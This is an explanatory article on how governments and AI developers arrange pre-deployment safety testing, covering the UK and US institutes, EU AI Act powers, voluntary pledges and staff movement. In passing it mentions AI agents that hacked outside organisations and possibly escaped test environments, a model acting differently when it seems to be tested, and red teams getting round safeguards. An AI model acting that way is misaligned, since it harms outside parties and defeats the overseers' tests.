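# Regulator–industry relationships in AI safety testing and oversight

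## Who tests AI models for governments, and with what powers

Governments have begun to test the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them. In most cases they can do so only because the developers agree. Regulator–industry relationships in AI safety testing are the resulting arrangements, which cover what companies provide, on what terms, and what officials can do when a company refuses.

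A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions or carrying out a series of tasks on a computer. A developer is a company that trains and releases frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it to the public.

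### What the tests look for

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, set out four testing priorities in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the name change. It tests for misuse, above all help with chemical or biological weapons and with cyber attacks, and for autonomy, meaning whether a model can carry out long sequences of actions in ways that might limit human oversight. It also tests how well a model's safeguards withstand attempts to get round them, and how the model affects individuals and society, for example by manipulating what people believe. By mid-2026 the institute was also studying loss of control more directly, including whether a model could copy itself or evade oversight.

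The cheapest tests are automated sets of questions, which software grades. In agent evaluations, testers give the model tools and a job with many steps. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or find weak points in its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. AISI arranged these methods in tiers. A light, automated round takes one to two weeks, including the report. If it finds something worrying, testers run a round with more manual work, and then, if necessary, experts work on it for several weeks.

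None of this testing certifies that a model is safe. AISI's staff wrote that the science was too young for outside tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, or that a particular attack gets past its safeguards. A test that finds no danger is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do.

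This is the main reason why governments need the developer's help. Before release, nobody outside the company has the model at all. After release, an outsider can use it as any customer would, but then meets the finished product, with its safeguards on, through an account whose traffic the company can record. Suppose such a model refuses a question about nerve agents. It may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and a trained habit of refusing. The tester needs to find out which, because an attacker who defeats the safeguards gets whatever lies behind them. Only the developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse. (Models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are open to download are a partial exception, since anyone can alter them after release.)

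### Testing bodies and regulators

A testing body is a government unit that evaluates models but cannot order a developer to do anything. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, impose penalties or stop an activity. The two may do similar daily work, and both may be on good terms with the companies, but only a regulator can use legal powers when a company refuses to cooperate.

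The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models. In mid-2026 it described itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It got early access to models by collaborating closely with the companies that develop them. This access is voluntary, meaning that developers grant it by agreement and may withdraw it.

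The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and in autumn 2026 the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, before the second renaming, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. It also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The center is also industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI.

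The EU AI Office is on the other side of the line. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and it enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, against "providers" of general-purpose models, the Act's term for developers. Their duties began in August 2025. The powers to enforce those duties followed on 2 August 2026, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. A later amending law, the Digital Omnibus, put off the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems until 2027 and 2028, but the powers over general-purpose models already apply, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In late 2026 they are these:

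- Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, officials can demand documents and information. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine.
- Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and the Commission can demand access to it, including the source code. It has to have a reason: either the documents were not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models.
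- Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk, and can have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding.
- Under Article 101, fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has so far used the lightest of these powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly firms that were not already in informal contact with the Office. In November the Commission asked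 OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent incidents involving their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaigners and researchers were by then urging EU leaders to ensure that evaluations, removal from the market and fines followed.

The regulator also works largely through dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with providers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Limited staffing may also encourage this approach. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Office appears to have fewer technical staff than AISI,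 which lacks its legal powers, though the comparison is rough because the two count staff differently.

There is also some doubt about how far the powers extend. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. One reason is that much of the Act concerns models on the market, and a model being tested inside a company may not be on the market yet.

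### A ladder of legal force

Government arrangements for testing AI models can be ranked on five levels by how much legal backing each has, which is a finer comparison than dividing them into "testing bodies" and "regulators".

The lowest is the public pledge, which a company can break at little risk except to its reputation. The current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord covers the companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

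A memorandum of understanding is a written arrangement between a government body and a particular company. It can set out in detail who does what, but it usually creates no duty that a court would enforce. CAISI's arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are of this type, although NIST calls them "agreements". They are more useful to a tester than a pledge because they cover actual models. NIST describes the product improvements that follow as voluntary.

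The third rung is the duty to report. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and in September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed such a report about its agents' use of an outside website. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, Cornelißen notes, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI met the duty. The United States has a similar duty, at least in name. In October a White House task force called the reporting and repair of security incidents an obligation for all AI companies, but its statement specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Without a penalty or a clear legal basis, such a duty is only slightly stronger than a pledge.

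The fourth rung is statutory access, which a law obliges the developer to give. The example is Article 92, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the details. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also have the provider switch off any logging that would track the evaluators. On paper, this is more access than AISI has said it needs.

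The strongest power is to stop a release. The EU does not license these models, so developers do not have to wait for permission. But in urgent cases the AI Act lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial review of the evidence points to a breach of the Act. Article 93 also allows for a recall after release.

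A government can have the power to withdraw a released AI model without having the power to require access before release. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two released Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The US government and AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. According to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026), the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July, and Anthropic still had no explanation for them. The department could thus cut off public access to a model, while CAISI, which is part of the department, still relied on agreements for access before release.

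### What a testing relationship has to settle

Governments and developers have to settle the same practical matters whether testing is voluntary or required by law. The table compares what AISI has asked of developers with what EU law allows the Commission to demand.

| Matter to settle | What the AI Security Institute asks for | What the European Commission can require |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model | The version due for release and a helpful-only version, with control over safeguards and the means to train the model further | Whatever access suits the evaluation, up to source code and weights |
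| How early | Enough time to test, check the results and report to the developer before release | Access by a deadline set in each decision, with no fixed link to the release date |
| How much inside information | Regular talks with the company's own evaluators, results of internal tests, details of planned safeguards | Documents and answers to questions, with fines for misleading ones |
| What confidentiality | A guarantee that the company will not log the tests | No logging, where the evaluation calls for it; experts must protect business secrets |
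| Who may publish | Nothing specified | Business secrets from formal proceedings stay confidential |

Timing is the biggest practical problem. Thorough testing takes weeks, and a company close to a launch may not want to allow that much time. AISI has considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the final one, though its staff concede that nobody has yet defined how similar it must be.

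Developers and testers both need confidentiality. Developers want to keep unreleased products secret, so AISI uses code names and restricts knowledge of each exercise to a named list of staff. Testers need to keep their questions from developers, who could otherwise prepare their models for the test and make the result less meaningful. Some questions also draw on classified knowledge of weapons or hostile groups, which is why CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

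Publication is the least settled of the five. AISI's account covers reporting results to the developer, but it leaves open how to disclose findings that bear on national security and does not specify who decides what the public may read. A tester that depends on voluntary access has reason to be careful about what it publishes, because a company that dislikes a report can withhold access to its next model.

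### Four views of the relationship

People who have thought about these arrangements disagree about what makes them work, and most of the disagreement falls into four views.

- Build trust first: officials learn most through rapport, the mutual trust and familiarity that officials and company staff build up in repeated dealings, so they should protect it even at some cost in formality.
- Keep a distance: closeness invites regulatory capture, in which an industry uses its influence to steer public oversight away from the public interest, and the revolving door, the movement of staff between a public body and the companies it oversees, makes this more likely.
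- Put law behind cooperation: officials should practise responsive regulation, starting with persuasion and moving to sanctions if a company does not cooperate, and for that they need sanctions to move to.
- Expect oversight to move only under public pressure: whatever officials and companies arrange between themselves, governments act when a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm or scandal, puts the problem on the political agenda.

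## How the testing relationships formed, 2023 to 2026

In the spring of 2023, most of the people testing frontier models for safety worked for the companies that built them. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of Britain's new AI taskforce that June. He recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* that the science and technology department had one AI researcher when he arrived. Officials needed the companies' models and, almost as much, their staff. In return they could offer public standing, and they could raise the prospect of legislation.

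### The pledges of 2023

Britain moved first, launching a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million in funding, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 12 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the country "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. The announcement was part of a pitch to founders and investors to build their companies in Britain, in which he asked whether they trusted "the people in charge to really get what you're trying to do" (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). A week later, it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

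The White House had called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and held another meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. On 21 July it announced voluntary commitments from seven developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the text in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised security testing before release, some of it by independent experts, and agreed to share information about managing risks with governments, but did not promise to let a government test their systems. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that an accompanying White House document limited the commitments further. Where they mentioned particular systems, they covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, which excluded the models already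 on sale.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined the voluntary commitments in September 2023. Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Several of these firms did not build frontier models, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much testing the commitments produced.

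White House officials called the pledges a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and said that an executive order was on its way and that they would pursue legislation. A company might have signed to influence those rules, to make them look less urgent, or because it meant to do the testing anyway. The pledge required the same of a company in each case, so signing it is weak evidence of motive.

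President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers share safety test results with the Commerce Department. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that officials were starting to apply the requirement in January 2024, although companies did not yet have to meet a common standard for the tests. For most of 2024, American officials were negotiating voluntary access while this compulsory reporting duty was in force. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

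### What the companies agreed at Bletchley Park

Sunak's government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies endorsed a statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Other accounts give eight or nine companies, probably because they count Google and Google DeepMind together, leave out xAI, or both. Ten countries, including the US, the UK, France, Germany and Japan, endorsed the statement, as did the European Union. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk but did not endorse the testing statement.

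Politicians described this as a firmer agreement than the text supports. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called it a "landmark agreement" to test new models together before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models. In the statement itself, participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and governments acknowledged an increasing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place, but no clause requires a company to hand over a model.

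The summit still seems to have put some pressure on companies in a way that ordinary meetings had not. It gave both sides a deadline for having something to announce, and it put company heads in front of the world's press beside the officials who wanted access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft all publicly welcomed the new AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had created from the taskforce. A company that had praised the institute in November would have found it awkward to refuse its first request in January. Such pressure works only on companies that care about looking responsible, and it fades with time.

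Some critics thought the agreed testing would come too late. The campaign group PauseAI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, called the agreement a step in the right direction but warned that companies could lose control of a model, or thieves could leak it, before anyone tested it for release.

### From the pledge to the first tests

Testing began within about three months. In February, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that his staff, which by then included 23 technical researchers, had started pre-deployment tests on models from leading companies. In May he confirmed that they had tested a frontier model before its release, but did not name it.

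The institute asked for little that a developer would find threatening. In its account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as "not a regulator" but a "secondary check", with no responsibility for release decisions. It would keep the details of its tests confidential, give companies feedback, and publish only a selection of results, holding back proprietary and security-related material. Companies still decided whether to release their models, which mattered most to them commercially. A new body with no legal powers probably needed to offer such terms to gain access, but they also meant that the public had to take much of its work on trust.

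Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that the AI Security Institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, and they named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it. The figure is a weak measure of privileged access, because the institute also tests models that anyone can use. The first reports on its blog devoted to pre-deployment tests of named models covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, and OpenAI's o1, in December. The institute carried out both tests jointly with its American counterpart. The two institutes had agreed that April to test models together and to share access and staff, so a developer that cooperated with one government could easily start working with the other.

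Companies have a reason to continue after the summit because the tests can be useful to them. The AI Security Institute employs specialists in breaking AI safeguards, and a developer would rather they found a weakness before an attacker did. In September 2025 the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had given its testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Better inside information helps the testers devise better attacks, which show the company more weaknesses to fix. This mutual benefit seems a more reliable basis for access than a public promise, at least for tests whose results the company wants.

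The partnership with Microsoft shows how long the process can take. Smith promised Microsoft's support in 2023, but the company announced its new agreement with the institute only in May 2026. The agreement covers ways of evaluating dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, along with research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* explains that testing for national security risks needs expertise that only government institutions like this one and the agencies around them have. A developer can hire its own biologists and hackers, but it cannot easily find out what an intelligence service knows about the people who would misuse its product.

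By then OpenAI had also pledged about £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control, and Microsoft had added support, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The fund totalled more than £27 million and supported 60 projects. The companies' contributions pay for research grants rather than testing, but the institute now raises part of a flagship programme's budget from companies whose models it evaluates.

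### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company that gives the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda were not legally binding.

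In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticized "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The center was to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign systems as well as American ones. It was also to represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, a task that makes it partly an advocate for the industry, whatever its evaluators do.

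The testing relationships continued after the change. In May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST reported that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the president's AI plan. By then the department had announced agreements with five developers. Meta, which had been at Bletchley, was not among them.

The 2025 statement gave the center the lead on *unclassified* evaluations, and the 2026 agreements extended its work to classified ones. Evaluators from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. NIST reported that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. It did not explain which company staff may take part in a classified test, or whether a developer whose staff lack security clearances learns the full result. If it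 does not, the exchange is less even than when the center gives feedback on ordinary safeguards, because the company gives the government its model and gets back only part of the finding.

The timing of these agreements suggests that companies may have cooperated partly to avoid stricter rules. The White House secured the 2023 pledges while drafting an executive order. The 2024 agreements came during a push for regulation that included a contested California bill, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted. The May 2026 agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering executive action on cybersecurity and the pre-clearance of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

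But such agreements take time to negotiate, and the same worry could have produced both the agreements and the proposals. In the spring of 2026, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials, giving them a reason to want both more testing and more rules. The dates are consistent with the idea that companies cooperate under the threat of legislation, but they do not show that any company would have refused without that threat.

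### What is public about the terms

Governments have announced these arrangements far more readily than they have published them. The table sets out the main ones.

| Arrangement | Is the full text public? | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Yes | Participants and shared aims | The statement sets no terms of access |
| US memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | No | Access before and after release, joint research, feedback | How early access starts, who may publish, how either side can end it |
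| UK memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Broad cooperation on the opportunities of AI | Detailed terms for testing |
| AISI and Microsoft, 2026 | No | Research topics, joint work to test frontier models | Which versions AISI receives, and when |
| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | No | Pre-deployment and later tests, classified settings | Deadlines, rules on publication, how the terms differ between companies |

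The British memoranda are public partly because testing is not their main subject. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* concerns the benefits of advanced AI and was published on 14 February 2025, the day the institute changed its name. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* followed that July. It raises the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute and is, in its own words, "voluntary, not legally binding". The government is courting both companies as investors and possible suppliers while its institute looks for faults in their models.

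The most important gap in the public record is the renegotiated American terms. The Commerce Department has explained whose priorities the new versions reflect, but not which clauses changed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the center gained earlier access, gave up some freedom to publish, or mostly just changed the name on the agreements.

### Staff who move between companies and testers

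Recruiting from the companies solved the problem Hogarth found in 2023, and within a year the institute had more than 30 researchers. In early 2024 the institute's "core KPI" for judging its own progress was its team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 150 to 168 between November and January. Much of that experience can be gained only at the developers, so the target gave the institute a reason to hire from them.

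Some of the institute's senior staff came from AI developers. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, became chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, who joined as research director, had led safety teams at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind. In late 2026, the AI Security Institute's website names six leaders. Two have worked for frontier developers (Leung, now vice-chair, and Pawan Mudigonda, a research director from Google DeepMind), and two have been technology investors (Hogarth and the director, Henry de Zoete). The other two are an Oxford professor and a long-serving member of the institute's staff. The institute does not break down its technical staff by previous employer, and there seems to be no public count of where its leavers go, so it is not known how many people have moved between the institute and industry in either direction.

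These recruits are part of the reason access came so quickly. Someone who has run safety work at a developer knows which internal versions of a model exist, what to ask for and whom to call. They also have former colleagues at the companies whose models are being tested, and may later work for those companies.

People have also moved from government to industry, most visibly at senior levels. Elizabeth Kelly, who announced the 2024 agreements as director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic, one of the two companies that had signed them. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft after leaving office. Neither move is evidence that a deal was improper, and people with these skills have few other places to work. But such moves make it reasonable to ask what officials negotiating with companies expect to do next.

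In the US, having worked at a developer may also have counted against people lately. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the center in 2026. Axios reported that he was pushed out after four days but gave no reason.

### Whether the Pentagon dispute spoiled the testing

Burns's removal came at a bad time for Anthropic in Washington. Early in 2026 the company had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. If the Pentagon's hostility spread to other parts of the government, it was likely to affect the voluntary testing agreement.

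The testing relationship seems to have held. In May a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). MeriTalk reported the same week that Anthropic had been in discussions with US officials about Mythos. Anthropic disclosed that by June the US government had helped test the safeguards of Fable 5 before its launch. This testing is the strongest evidence, because an agreement can stay in force after the parties stop using it.

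The spokesperson did not address the dispute, however, and because the updated terms are unpublished, outsiders could not tell if access had become slower or narrower. This may also have been a favourable case, because the center belongs to the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, and Mythos had just made Anthropic's models the ones officials most wanted to examine. A company with a less interesting model might have been shut out or walked away.

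The company continued to cooperate with one department despite its dispute with another, but this cooperation did not protect it from the Commerce Department's export controls in June.

### Europe's code of practice

In the European Union, the law came first. The AI Act set out broad duties for general-purpose models and had the AI Office arrange a code of practice to turn them into specific steps. Providers that follow the code can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse to sign have the same duties but must show compliance another way. Companies had a strong reason to take part in the drafting because their obligations were already fixed and they could negotiate only the details.

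The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the work, and nearly a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, commented on three drafts. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. It calls for their developers to do their own tests and, with some exceptions, to bring in qualified outside evaluators.

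The participants did not all have the same access. Under the Act, the AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society groups, academics and others may "support the process". Providers also had their own workshops with the experts drafting the code. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access and had weakened the drafts. The Commission said that the process was open to all interested parties, and that it held workshops with providers because they would have to apply the code.

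Developers know best which tests are practical, which is a fair reason for holding the workshops, but it is unclear whether the workshops changed the text. The third draft did shorten the list of risks that every signatory must assess, as the campaigners had feared. However, the companies were not the only ones pressing for a lighter code, since the US government also lobbied against it.

About two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

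Refusing had different consequences here than it would have had at Bletchley. A company that stays away from the British institute has no obligations to it, whereas Meta was still bound by the Act and gave up only the simplest way to show compliance. The drafting also gave the AI Office working contacts at many of the companies it would later supervise, which probably helps explain why its first formal requests went mainly to other firms.

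## The case for building trust first

British ministers have defended voluntary testing more fully than anyone else. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made the argument in July 2026 in evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He told MPs that Britain sees frontier models before release "as a result of capability, not statute". He said Britain had hired people the companies found worth working with, so the companies had given them access. He did not rule out a law, but he thought anyone proposing to replace a working method should first show that the replacement would work as well.

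This is a view about the order in which to do things, and most of its holders accept that some law may follow. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute, still says that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Developers know far more about their models than officials do.
2. What officials learn goes out of date within months.
3. A law written early would therefore require the wrong tests.
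4. Companies tell more to people they trust than to people who may punish them.
5. So officials should build trust and expertise now, and write binding rules once they know what to put in them.

### What officials cannot learn on their own

When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, governments could not verify AI companies' own test results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) concluded that governments had to understand the technology better before they could regulate it well. It also described a role for a "trusted actor" between the companies. Competition law and trade secrecy discourage rival developers from sharing information with each other, but each could share it with a government body, which could pass on whatever was safe to share.

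A legal power to demand information helps only if officials know what to ask for. Suppose an engineer notices that a half-trained model behaves differently when it seems to be under test. Officials have never heard of this, so their formal request does not cover it, and the lawyer who answers it has no reason to volunteer the information. The engineer might well mention it to a tester they talk to every week. This is probably the best argument for trust, because a fine for false answers does not lead companies to disclose what officials never asked about.

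Companies also report back to testers after a test. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, describes how companies respond when his team reports a problem: "They try to fix it, report something back to us". Microsoft said it took part because of the government's security expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that his company would keep working with the institute "to ensure secure deployment". He also looked forward to Anthropic's model Claude helping British government agencies, so the government was a possible customer as well as a tester.

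Early access can be useful even to a government that cannot stop a release. In June 2026 a peer complained that the institute had found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and that the company had released the model anyway. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that the government had used what it learned, particularly about Anthropic's Mythos model, to advise companies and regulators on their defences. The reply did not answer the complaint, but a few weeks' warning of a new hacking tool is still useful.

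Trust has given the institute's researchers access to companies' leading models, but The Star reported in May 2026 that the researchers do not receive information about how companies train and build them.

### Why early rules might require the wrong tests

Jade Leung of the institute told the same reporters that "the relative speed of the technology" compared with governments kept her up at night. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of how rules can fall behind. Many proposals identified frontier models by a threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training. Developers then began to make "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra trial-and-error training on top of an existing model. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, though they were plainly at the frontier. Developers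 also update their models almost weekly, so it can be hard to say which version a test result describes.

The same problem came up again in 2026 with AI agents. As eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) pointed out, a testing law would now have to specify whether it covers the model alone or also its tools, passwords and internet connection. A law written in 2023 would probably have covered only the model.

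But this is only an argument against writing technical tests into an act of Parliament. A law can instead require developers to give access and let officials choose the tests. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), which the think tank wrote with people it had convened from industry, universities and civil society, recommended leaving thresholds, measurements and the terms of model access mostly to expert bodies. Ball would apply the law to firms, which change more slowly than their models.

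The think tank also argued in its paper that the testing institute should never become a regulator, because it would lose its standing as a trusted technical body. Parliament could make the institute independent by law and give the enforcement powers to another body. This separation might not fully protect trust, because the think tank also wanted the institute to share information with regulators so that they could hold developers to account, and a company that knew this might tell the institute less.

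### Bardach and Kagan on legalistic inspection

The idea that companies confide in officials they trust long predates AI testing. In *Going by the Book* (1982), Bardach and Kagan drew on extensive interviews with American officials and businesses to argue that flexible enforcement works better than legalistic enforcement, in which inspectors apply each rule as written and penalise every breach.

*Going by the Book* opens with the example of an aluminium smelter. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, required a second exit in public gathering places, and its inspectors applied the rule to the smelter's ten lunchrooms. The rooms had cinder-block walls, and their doors opened onto side corridors, away from the molten metal. In 15 years nothing had happened to suggest that workers might be trapped there. The company's safety director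 put the cost of new doors at $6,000 a room and said he could reduce real risks elsewhere with the money. The $60,000 total was more than twice what the company had paid in OSHA fines over seven years.

A rule can do more good than harm overall and still make no sense in a particular building, a problem Bardach and Kagan call "site-level unreasonableness". Enforcing the rule there wastes money, and managers who feel that inspectors are punishing them for trivia become resentful. They do only what the rule requires, contest the penalties, and stop mentioning problems that the inspector has not found. The inspector then loses the best source of information about dangers that no rule covers. A good inspector lets some small breaches go and gets more effort on the serious ones in return. According to *Environmental Enforcement*, critics of the US Environmental Protection Agency similarly argued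 that if the agency acted more as an adviser and less as a policeman, companies would be more open with it and the same goals would cost less.

The lunchroom story is one-sided evidence. Bardach and Kagan did not investigate the details, and a company's safety director is hardly a neutral witness. They do supply the answer that an OSHA official might give. An agency responsible for almost five million workplaces has to simplify its rules, and inspectors with discretion are open to manipulation and bribery. In their opinion both sides are right. (Later studies of nursing homes tested the link between trust and compliance more directly.)

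The book also fits AI only in part. OSHA's trouble came from applying one rule to many different workplaces, whereas a regulator of frontier AI would deal with a few dozen firms at most and could get to know each of them. An AI rule is more likely to become unreasonable by going out of date. Bardach and Kagan make a good case for enforcing the law with some judgement, but even the flexible inspector worked for an agency that could issue penalties, so their argument does not support going without a law.

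### How early trust could speed up a later law

Supporters of this view expect cooperation now to make later regulation faster and better. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, October 2026) compared AI with the cotton mills. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that laws need expert institutions behind them. That seems right, but the history supports the need for law at least as much as the need for expertise, because the act that created the inspectors also gave them the power to enter the mills.

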